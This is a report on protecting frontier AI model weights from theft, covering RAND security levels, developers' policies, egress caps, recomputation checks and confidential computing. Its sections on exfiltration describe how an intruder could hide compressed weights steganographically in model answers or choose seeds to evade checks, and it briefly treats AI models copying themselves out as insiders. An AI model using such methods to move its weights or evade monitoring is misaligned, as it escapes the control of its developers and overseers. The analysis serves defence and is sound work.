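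The draft covers only measures that developers must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. It adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, many of which a developer would also need. It mainly concerns a company close to fully automating AI research, which would have to protect its research secrets as well as its weights. The company would also have to protect what goes into its models, which an attacker could poison, and what comes out, which an attacker could use for distillation.

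The main requirements are:

- Isolated networks: Models run on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" within it, each inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if everything else fails.
- Secure buildings: Rooms follow the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and people enter through double doors that stop anyone slipping in behind them.
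- Shielding: Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a spy could pick up and interpret. Racks holding the weights must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which means to one ten-billionth of their power.
- Vetted staff: Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, always with at least two present, and the company rechecks their backgrounds every 13 months.
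- Trusted hardware: Accelerators must prove their identity and refuse unauthorised code. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

These rules would apply to offices as well as data centres. Google DeepMind would need secure rooms at its London headquarters for its researchers to use the isolated network there.

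The rules could also change how developers train models. Sites that share a training run have to keep exchanging large updates, and under the draft, any transfer above an enclave's data limit must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites swapping disks once a day for some kinds of training, but they accept that training across several sites might prove infeasible.

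The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company would build the rooms and order the chips early, but accept the daily inconvenience only once its models justified it. The draft's $1 billion figure is the budget of the attacker that SL5 should withstand, not the cost of compliance.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top-tier state. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The draft treats AI models that might try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to them for a later version.

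### A national effort to reach SL5

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and that companies are unlikely to build one without US government support. It proposes a two-to-three-year programme led from the White House, beginning with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

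Full-scale data centres would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is several times Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024, although developers' budgets have grown since. The US government would own the sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Other parts of the plan cost less and could start sooner. The NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would test developers' systems every quarter with attacks that commercial testers cannot reproduce, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real employees' login details. Intelligence agencies would share warnings about states' plans, and more company staff would get security clearances to read them. Stricter background checks might need changes to employment law, for which Nevo sees a precedent in the nuclear industry.

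Government agencies could supply the skills and secret intelligence that companies lack. However, government ownership would also give the US administration physical control over the leading models, which could make it easier to decide which allies may use them. A British government that welcomed the extra security might therefore want an agreement on access first.

Companies are also hiring people with some of this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work, but hiring them does not give a company current secret intelligence.

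### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, agreed on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly this level.

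Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the exact rating, because an outsider could miss a strong defence that the company keeps secret or a serious weakness that the company itself has not noticed.

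The objection matters much less for state attackers, because Anthropic itself concedes the point. In its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 insufficient. It treated sophisticated insiders and states that chain together new zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard. So Anthropic disputes how the assessments were made, but does not claim to have reached SL4.

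The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also bears on whether Anthropic meets SL3. RAND's OC3 class includes a single insider who already has access to sensitive systems. Anthropic's policy has similarly defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A company that does not claim to stop such an insider falls short of SL3 in one respect, even if it keeps out criminal gangs. The gap may be small in practice, because Anthropic's current security standard, when introduced in 2025, included two-person approval for access to weights.

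In 2026, OpenAI left spare copies of a research model's weights in its research systems until after the Hugging Face break-in. RAND recommends storing weights centrally at SL3, so OpenAI had not fully implemented one of the basic SL3 measures, at least for that model.

Anthropic's security incident that year involved access to a model, not its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip. Because nobody took weights or reached the core network, the incident is weak evidence about weight security, but it shows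 that Anthropic could miss misuse by its suppliers' staff.

A company's own account of its security can also be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, highlights a gap in Anthropic's safety filters that the company did not notice for 11 months. Those filters protect against misuse by account holders, not theft, but a gap that went unnoticed for so long is a good reason to want assessors with access to internal systems.

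The newspaper's ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google, which has defended its networks against state hackers for many years, is better protected, or whether smaller developers are less well protected.

### What developers have committed to

By August 2025, 11 companies had published safety policies that covered the security of weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The commitments vary greatly in how precise they are:

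| Developer | Policy | What it commits to or recommends for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Keeps at least its present protections; recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models are more dangerous |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
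| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Requires stronger security for models with "High" capability, without naming a class of attacker it should stop |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | For models with critical risks, restricts access to a few experts and prevents theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Aims to stop theft by a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state |

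xAI's aim corresponds roughly to SL3, while Meta's wording lets commercial considerations limit how much protection it provides. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, since SL2 would not stop a criminal gang or an insider. He also criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions may no longer apply. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

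One of those revisions weakened Anthropic's commitments. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. But it says Anthropic cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

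Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It also sets 1 July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by then. If both dates proved right, Anthropic would have models that, under its own recommendation, need security of about SL4, months before it had finished a programme that may not reach that level.

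The roadmap has other security goals that would make theft by insiders harder. By January 2027 Anthropic wants to keep a central record of all its critical development work and use AI to search it for suspicious behaviour by staff, intruders and AI models. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic calls all of these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it withholds some details that would help attackers.

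### Whether anyone can reach SL5

Few of the people working on SL5 think a developer could reach it today. They disagree about how soon one could and whether a private company could do it at all. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is the most optimistic, although its draft leaves open whether government help will be necessary. Nevo thinks it will be, at least for building the data centres.

In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, a central part of the plan, would be feasible in the next one to two years, which was when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments that run its main kinds of work under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had focused mostly on measuring lost productivity and had not built the physical security to match. The prototypes are encouraging evidence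 that the work can be done on an isolated network, but they do not show that the network would keep out a state attacker.

Intelligence agencies have run isolated networks for decades, so the task force is adapting proven methods. However, isolation can fail, as it did in 2008 when malware from an infected memory stick reached classified US military networks. The suspected Chinese breach of sensitive CIA and FBI networks, reported on the same day as the developers' ratings, suggests that even organisations devoted to secrecy struggle to keep out a capable state. An AI company would have to do at least as well as these organisations, with staff used to open offices and quick experiments.

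A developer can benefit from meeting only part of the standard. For example, physical limits on outgoing data would hinder any remote thief, including one who has bypassed every password. A company that reached SL4 would still be at risk from a state that made stealing its weights a top priority, but that state would have to use some of its rarest tools, which might then stop working against other targets.

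### How much strict security slows research

Rosen said companies need isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less staff access to sensitive information. These measures could also slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). For example, AI researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again, many times a day. They could not do this inside a weight enclave under the draft standard, which bans interactive coding there and requires every program to pass testing before it runs.

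Thiergart and colleagues would keep the enclaves small to limit the disruption to research. Researchers, or AI models working for them, could still run untested experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. The restrictions would mainly slow work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and fine-tuning. They would also hinder some safety research, because studying how a model works internally requires reading its weights.

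How much a security slowdown matters to a company depends on its lead over its rivals. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and strict security slows its research by 10%. A rival working at full speed would catch up in 30 months, or in 10 months if the slowdown were 30%. Anthropic has been measuring the slowdown in its prototypes but has published no figure. If every leading developer accepted the same rules, they would all slow down and the leader would stay about as far ahead.

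Theft can also destroy a lead, and much faster, because a rival state that copied the weights would have the model within weeks. A country worried about competition with China might therefore gain from security that slowed its own companies somewhat. That trade makes much more sense for a model that could speed up all later research than for one that open-weight developers will match in a few months, where the benefit is too brief to make it a good one.

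Strict security also requires staff. In its 2025 security standard, Anthropic expected about 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. The standard is not designed to stop the most capable states, so SL5 would presumably require a larger share.

### Why companies may spend too little

Companies have a commercial incentive to protect their weights because a competitor with a copy could take their customers. This incentive is weakest against intelligence services, the thieves that most worry governments, because a service that quietly used a stolen model for spying would not take any customers.

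Nevo describes this as a problem of externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the company. Suppose that spending $1 billion on security would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The spending would save society $2.4 billion on average, but only $400 million of that would go to the company, so the company would lose money by protecting the weights. These figures are invented, but the company would make the same choice whenever security is expensive and most of the harm falls on others.

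Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its own commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

This argument is convincing for measures as disruptive as an isolated network, though it also suits companies that don't want to slow down. It is much less convincing for cheaper steps, such as removing spare copies of weights or monitoring contractors' accounts more closely, which a developer could take without falling behind competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what developers say about the risks and what they spend on security. She told the Financial Times that they could do "a lot more" and should be required to.

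A common security requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stronger protection, at least among the companies it covered, but it would not automatically protect Britain's interests. If someone used a stolen American model to disrupt hospitals in Manchester, most of the harm would fall on people outside the developer and the United States. An American regulator weighing security against research speed might therefore reasonably settle for less protection than the UK would want.

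## Limits and checks on data leaving AI servers

A thief who has got past a developer's passwords and monitoring still has to move the weights out of the data centre. They can leave only physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through the network connection (Karvonen 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). An egress limit caps how much data may go out over the network in a given time, which slows the theft whatever flaw the thief used to get in.

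A cap like this could help protect weights because they are enormous compared with the text that a model sends to its users. It would do little to protect most other secrets, because a password or a page of research notes takes up almost no space. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives 10 pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The one-terabyte model described earlier is as large as a day's text for 33 million users.

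### How long a transfer takes

The shortest possible time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days. If the thief first compresses the file by some factor, both times shrink by the same factor:

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabytes a day |
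|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 50 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 14 days |

The last row uses the setting at which Brown and colleagues got a small model to keep nearly all of its ability.

A slow transfer gives the developer's staff more chances to notice the theft, and it shortens the thief's lead. In the earlier example, a thief who copied a model on its release day had a five-month lead over open-weight models. If the transfer took 100 days, the lead would be less than two months.

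### How low a developer can set the limit

The cap has to be high enough to let through the text sent to customers. If each customer receives 30 kilobytes of text a day, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for about 330,000 people. A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model, so a cap that allowed all of it would not delay a thief for long.

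*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argued that such limits could still work for a developer's best model. A developer that expected a model to write far more tokens than it has parameters would usually do better to train a larger model, so the amount of text should stay roughly in proportion to the size of the weights. Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes writing a short book for everyone on earth. If the developer could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

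The same books would be ten times the size of a one-terabyte model, and Greenblatt later found the idea less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models. However, much of what newer models generate is reasoning that the user never sees, and it does not have to leave the building, which makes limits more workable. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, originally guessed at a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

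A developer can also compress the text by keeping a small, less sensitive model outside the protected servers and an identical copy inside. Both copies predict the next token, so the protected servers need to send only enough data to correct the predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chat text to about 9% of its original size by tuning the small model to the topic, half the size they achieved without tuning. In a separate test without tuning, they had the large model rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible before compressing them, and the answers shrank to between 3% and 4% of their original size. Compression of that order would cut the output of the service with 100 million users to roughly 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity would still need about 10 days to take the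 one-terabyte file.

In their most extreme scheme, only ten yes-or-no answers leave the protected servers. The small model attempts a problem, asks the large model ten questions about its attempt, and revises its solution. The researchers report that this closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. Of the school maths problems that only the large model had solved, the small model corrected 23% using the large model's answers and 19% using its own. The large model could also see the correct solution, which it could not with a real customer's problem.

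### Compressing the weights before stealing them

Brown and colleagues studied how compression could help an attacker steal model weights. They assume the attacker has already taken over a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The developer allows only as much network capacity as customers need, and inspects outgoing traffic to check that it looks like normal answers. The attacker therefore uses steganography (hiding data in ordinary-looking material) to send pieces of the weights inside plausible answers to accounts they control.

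The researchers compressed the weights by replacing small groups of numbers with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. This damaged the model, so they repaired it with further training. A commercial service could not easily use this method, because its compressed model must run quickly and well for every request, but a thief can spend weeks unpacking and repairing the model once, then run it at full size.

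The repair takes little computing compared with the original training. For the smaller of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, it used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion in the original training. The researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge in the repaired model must have come from the compressed weights. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

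| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression for a loss of 1.6 points is generously rounded up from a 14-fold result. The larger model lost far more, possibly because its repair used only 50 million tokens. The claim that compression could reach 100-fold rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed close to the originals even at a tenth of a bit each, but the researchers did not test whether that compressed model still worked.

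All of this is weak evidence about frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger and do long chains of reasoning that a multiple-choice test does not measure. Part of the saving may also have been made already, because the one-terabyte model stores only 8 bits per parameter. Reducing that to 1.15 bits would shrink the model sevenfold, not 14-fold.

To estimate how long a theft would take, Brown and colleagues assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each (3.6 terabytes), 200,000 accounts under the attacker's control, and hidden data making up a tenth of the output. If users receive only text, 0.6 gigabytes of hidden data can leave each day. These times follow from their inputs:

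| What the average user receives | Full-size weights | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The inputs are rough, and Brown and colleagues call 32-fold compression extreme, though they report that models keep some of their ability at that level. Even so, the kind of output matters as much as compression. They suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

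How much compression helps the thief also depends on how well the developer monitors its servers. At the paper's assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, an attacker using text and images would succeed 89% of the time without compression. If the daily chance were 5%, uncompressed theft would almost always fail, but compressed theft would still succeed 83% of the time. Compression therefore helps the thief most when the developer's monitoring is good enough to catch a slow theft but not a quick one.

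Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the difficulty by only 3% to 10%. In another defence, the server regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could convert a single layer back to a standard form and quickly get it working, but rebuilding the whole model appeared to be much harder.

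The researchers preferred the third defence, a watermark that records where and when a particular copy of the weights was in use. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but repairing the compressed model took a billion, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark does not prevent theft, and investigators would need a copy of the stolen weights to read it.

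### Checking answers by recomputation

Karvonen's early idea for detecting hidden data was to flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. An attacker can evade this filter by choosing only plausible words. A stricter check is possible because software, rather than chance, determines which words a model produces.

For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible choice, and the software picks one using numbers that look random but are determined by a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer log all prompts, answers and seeds, and have a separate server recompute a random sample. An intruder who changes an answer to carry hidden data has to use some tokens that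 the unaltered calculation would not have picked.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model has to write one token at a time, while the checking server already has the whole answer and can process every token at once. This uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently. The developer can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

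Checking is difficult because repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same result, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with the number of requests a chip is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks. The researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. About 95% of the points in its answers had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. With a different model on their own equipment, where they controlled the conditions, 99.8% of points had only one.

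A developer that required an exact match would flag many legitimate answers. If it accepted any token that rounding could explain, an intruder could choose between nearly tied tokens and hide a little data in each choice. Rinberg and colleagues instead score each token by how likely rounding is to have produced it, and treat an unlikely token as less serious if it was among the model's top few choices.

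The researchers tested the system on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculated that an intruder could extract less than 0.5% of the data that unchecked answers could carry, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. This figure is an upper limit on what could escape unnoticed. They did not measure what share of real attacks the system would catch.

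The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the main text gives it as 0.01% of tokens but the abstract gives 0.01, which would be 1%. At the lower rate, a legitimate 500-token answer has a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token. At the higher rate, it almost certainly contains one. Either way, staff at a large service could not investigate every flag and would have to look for accounts or machines with unusually many. The researchers leave each developer to decide how to combine the flags.

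If a site sends out 1 terabyte a day, the check increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. Compressing the model to 144 gigabytes would cut that to about 29 days. Checks and caps work much better together. On a site limited to 10 gigabytes of uncompressed text a day, an intruder could hide at most 50 megabytes a day, and even the compressed model would take nearly eight years to steal.

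These times assume that the result holds for commercial systems, which is uncertain. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text, and the researchers warn that some versions of this technique could let more hidden data through. They also do not establish whether an attacker could find prompts that produce unusually many near-ties. The method checks only text, so it would not find data hidden in images or speech.

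### What limits and checks cannot stop

Recomputation works only if the intruder cannot control the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers the developer will check, or choose the seeds. An intruder who chooses the seeds can try many and send only the correctly computed answers that happen to encode the data they want to smuggle out. The checking server therefore needs stronger protection than the servers it checks. This is feasible because it does not have to be fast and can be almost completely cut off from the outside world.

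Caps and checks on outgoing data do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Greenblatt would still count it as a big win if thieves had to resort to that, since most of the world's hackers will never get near the building. Employees who work on models elsewhere in the company are a harder problem, because they may be able to use their own valid credentials to copy a complete model to outside storage without touching the servers that answer customers.

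Backups offer another way around egress limits. A thief might copy an encrypted backup from a less protected system, and would then need only the key from the secure one. A key is a few dozen bytes long, too small for any practical egress limit to stop.

A cap also has to cover every connection, including those for software updates, logs and maintenance. Before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got online through a server meant to supply them with software. The amounts allowed at separate sites also add up. If a developer runs the same model at 20 sites, each capped at 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder with access to all of them could take a different part from each and have the one-terabyte file in five days.

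Caps on outgoing data are hardest to use at sites where large transfers are normal. Engineers who train a model regularly save full copies of it and send them to other data centres, so a terabyte transfer may be routine. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving such transfers onto encrypted disks. This closes the network route, but guards and couriers then have to protect the disks.

An intruder who controls the developer's servers may not need to move the weights. They could run the model there, without filters or monitoring, and send out only the results. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, though still potentially a huge problem. The developer can at least end it by finding the intruder and closing the way in. Distillation also gets past both defences, because the answers it collects are genuine model outputs.

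### Which developers report using egress limits

Anthropic has given the clearest account of such limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reported that the company had put "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, a measure it called more experimental than its other new controls. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting them up had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which it said had improved its ability to detect intruders. An Anthropic employee also co-wrote both the answer-compression study and the recomputation study, which suggests that the company is interested in these methods but does not show that it uses them.

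OpenAI's statements are vaguer. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) lists "egress controls" among OpenAI's safeguards without saying whether they cap the volume of data. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a rule that blocks outgoing connections from research systems unless OpenAI has approved them. This rule restricts where data can go but not how much can be sent, so a thief who took over an approved destination could send the whole weights file there unless a separate cap applied.

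Neither company's account gives a limit in gigabytes per day. Without that figure and the size of the model, outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

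## Encrypted and hardware-bound weights

A cap on outgoing data slows an intruder who can already read the weights. Encryption is meant to stop the intruder from reading them at all. It works well for a file on a disk, because someone who copies the file without the key gets only scrambled data. But a model cannot normally run on encrypted weights. The accelerator computes each token from the weights' real values, so some machine has to decrypt them first.

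*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that until recently companies could encrypt data in storage and on the network but not while a computer was using it. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights in memory. In a rented data centre, that may include the cloud company's administrators. The attacker Brown and colleagues imagined, who had taken over a server, could read its weights because of this gap.

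### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing closes much of the gap by making the chips, not the operating system, decide who can read the weights. With Nvidia's accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the process has five steps:

1. Secure start-up: When the server is switched on, each piece of software checks the digital signature of the next one before running it. The accelerator runs only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed.
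2. A protected virtual machine: The server's main processor sets aside a section of the server and encrypts its memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives. Intel and AMD both sell processors that do this.
3. Attestation: The processor and the accelerator produce signed evidence of what they are running. It includes "measurements", which are short codes calculated from the software that change if anyone alters it. The accelerator signs with a secret key that Nvidia fused into it at the factory.
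4. Key release: A checking service compares the measurements with approved values. If they match, the developer's key server sends the decryption key to the protected virtual machine.
5. Isolated processing: The protected machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted link. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory.

Attestation usually happens only at start-up, so it does not delay individual answers, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

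An intruder with full control of the server's ordinary operating system should then find only encrypted data. A thief who steals an encrypted backup should also be unable to decrypt it, because the key server would not send the key to the thief's computer.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. An intruder who finds a flaw in the serving program can attack from inside the protected machine, where the weights are readable. A malicious update that the developer approved by mistake, like the one SolarWinds sent its customers, would also pass the check. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine approved operations in an order that leaks data. An employee who can change the list of approved software can defeat the scheme, so the developer still needs rules such as two-person approval.

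### What current accelerators offer

Nvidia has improved this protection with each generation. Blackwell added encrypted links between accelerators, and Vera Rubin extended the protected group from one server to a whole rack:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | The accelerators in one server | Links between accelerators are unencrypted when several work together |
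| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 accelerators, with encrypted links | Customers cannot verify the software that manages the switches between accelerators |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 accelerators, with encrypted links | Larger clusters need several protected groups |

On Hopper, NVIDIA left out encryption between accelerators to improve performance. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that on Blackwell, the data-centre operator still controls the switches and attestation does not cover their settings. Thiergart and colleagues add that Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected machine to isolate its memory and verify its code, so a break in the processor's protection can undermine the accelerator's too. NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin chips as in full production.

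Sources disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says they are. Yin and Wang, citing an analysis of the chip's design, report that the accelerator blocks access to this memory without encrypting it, which is consistent with the nearly normal speed of calculations inside the accelerator. The difference matters because blocking access gives less protection than encryption against someone who can physically tap the memory.

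According to *AI Security Priorities*, OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the systems that handle customers' requests. The agenda does not report how much of either company's service already uses it.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 accelerator multiplied large tables of numbers at 99.8% of its normal speed. Moving data between the main processor and the accelerator causes the delay, because each transfer must be encrypted and takes a fixed amount of time to set up. Standard serving software makes many tiny transfers because they take almost no time on an unprotected machine.

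| Source | Test | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Answering requests on B300s, tuned software | 1% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests on B200s, tuned software | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests on B200s, standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Yin and Wang | Answering requests on B300s, before fixes | 13% to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |

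NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 tests reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%. Some tasks can lose more even with tuned software. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% when the model wrote short answers. All three sources have a commercial interest in the technology, so the higher losses they report are more convincing than the lower ones.

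Software accounts for most of the difference in lost speed. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a model from 287 seconds to 8.4. A developer with 10,000 accelerators would need about 310 more to make up for a 3% loss, but about 5,400 more for a 35% loss. At a 3% loss, cost is a weak reason not to protect the systems that answer customers.

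### Training across thousands of accelerators

Training is harder to protect because the accelerators constantly exchange updates to the weights. At the 10% to 13% loss measured on eight accelerators, a 90-day training run would take 100 to 103 days. The loss could be larger in a real cluster, where data also moves between servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that traffic, but they expect it to be harder to handle.

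A run on 100,000 accelerators, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for one large OpenAI model, would fill about 1,390 Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia sells network cards that can encrypt traffic between racks, but the developer also has to confirm that every rack is running approved software. If each rack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that check because of a harmless fault, all of them would pass only about 25% of the time. The developer would therefore need a safe way to start without the racks that failed. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, Nvidia said that attesting even dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system was a challenge.

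### Physical and side-channel attacks

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected virtual machines of both Intel and AMD. A small device fitted between the processor and a memory module records the encrypted traffic between them. The researchers worked out secret keys from these recordings, including some that sign attestation evidence. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Two similar attacks published weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

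Losing a signing key could be worse than exposing one server's memory, because someone with the key can forge evidence that an unprotected machine is protected. Researchers have shown that such forgeries also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, because the accelerator's protection depends on the processor's. A server that releases decryption keys to any machine with valid-looking evidence might then send the thief the key to the weights.

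The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks are "out of scope", and Intel took the same position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel added that owners can use attestation to show which machines are physically under their control. A developer could therefore release keys only to machines on its own list. This would stop a server elsewhere from obtaining keys with forged evidence, but it would not prevent an attack on a listed machine.

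The makers' position is reasonable for a developer that runs its own well-guarded data centre, but less reassuring for one that rents. NVIDIA promises that Vera Rubin will protect models even from the cloud provider's infrastructure, but the provider's staff have physical access to the machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have given up physical resistance for speed, so customers still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. Weights held abroad have the same weakness, because the host government could seize the server.

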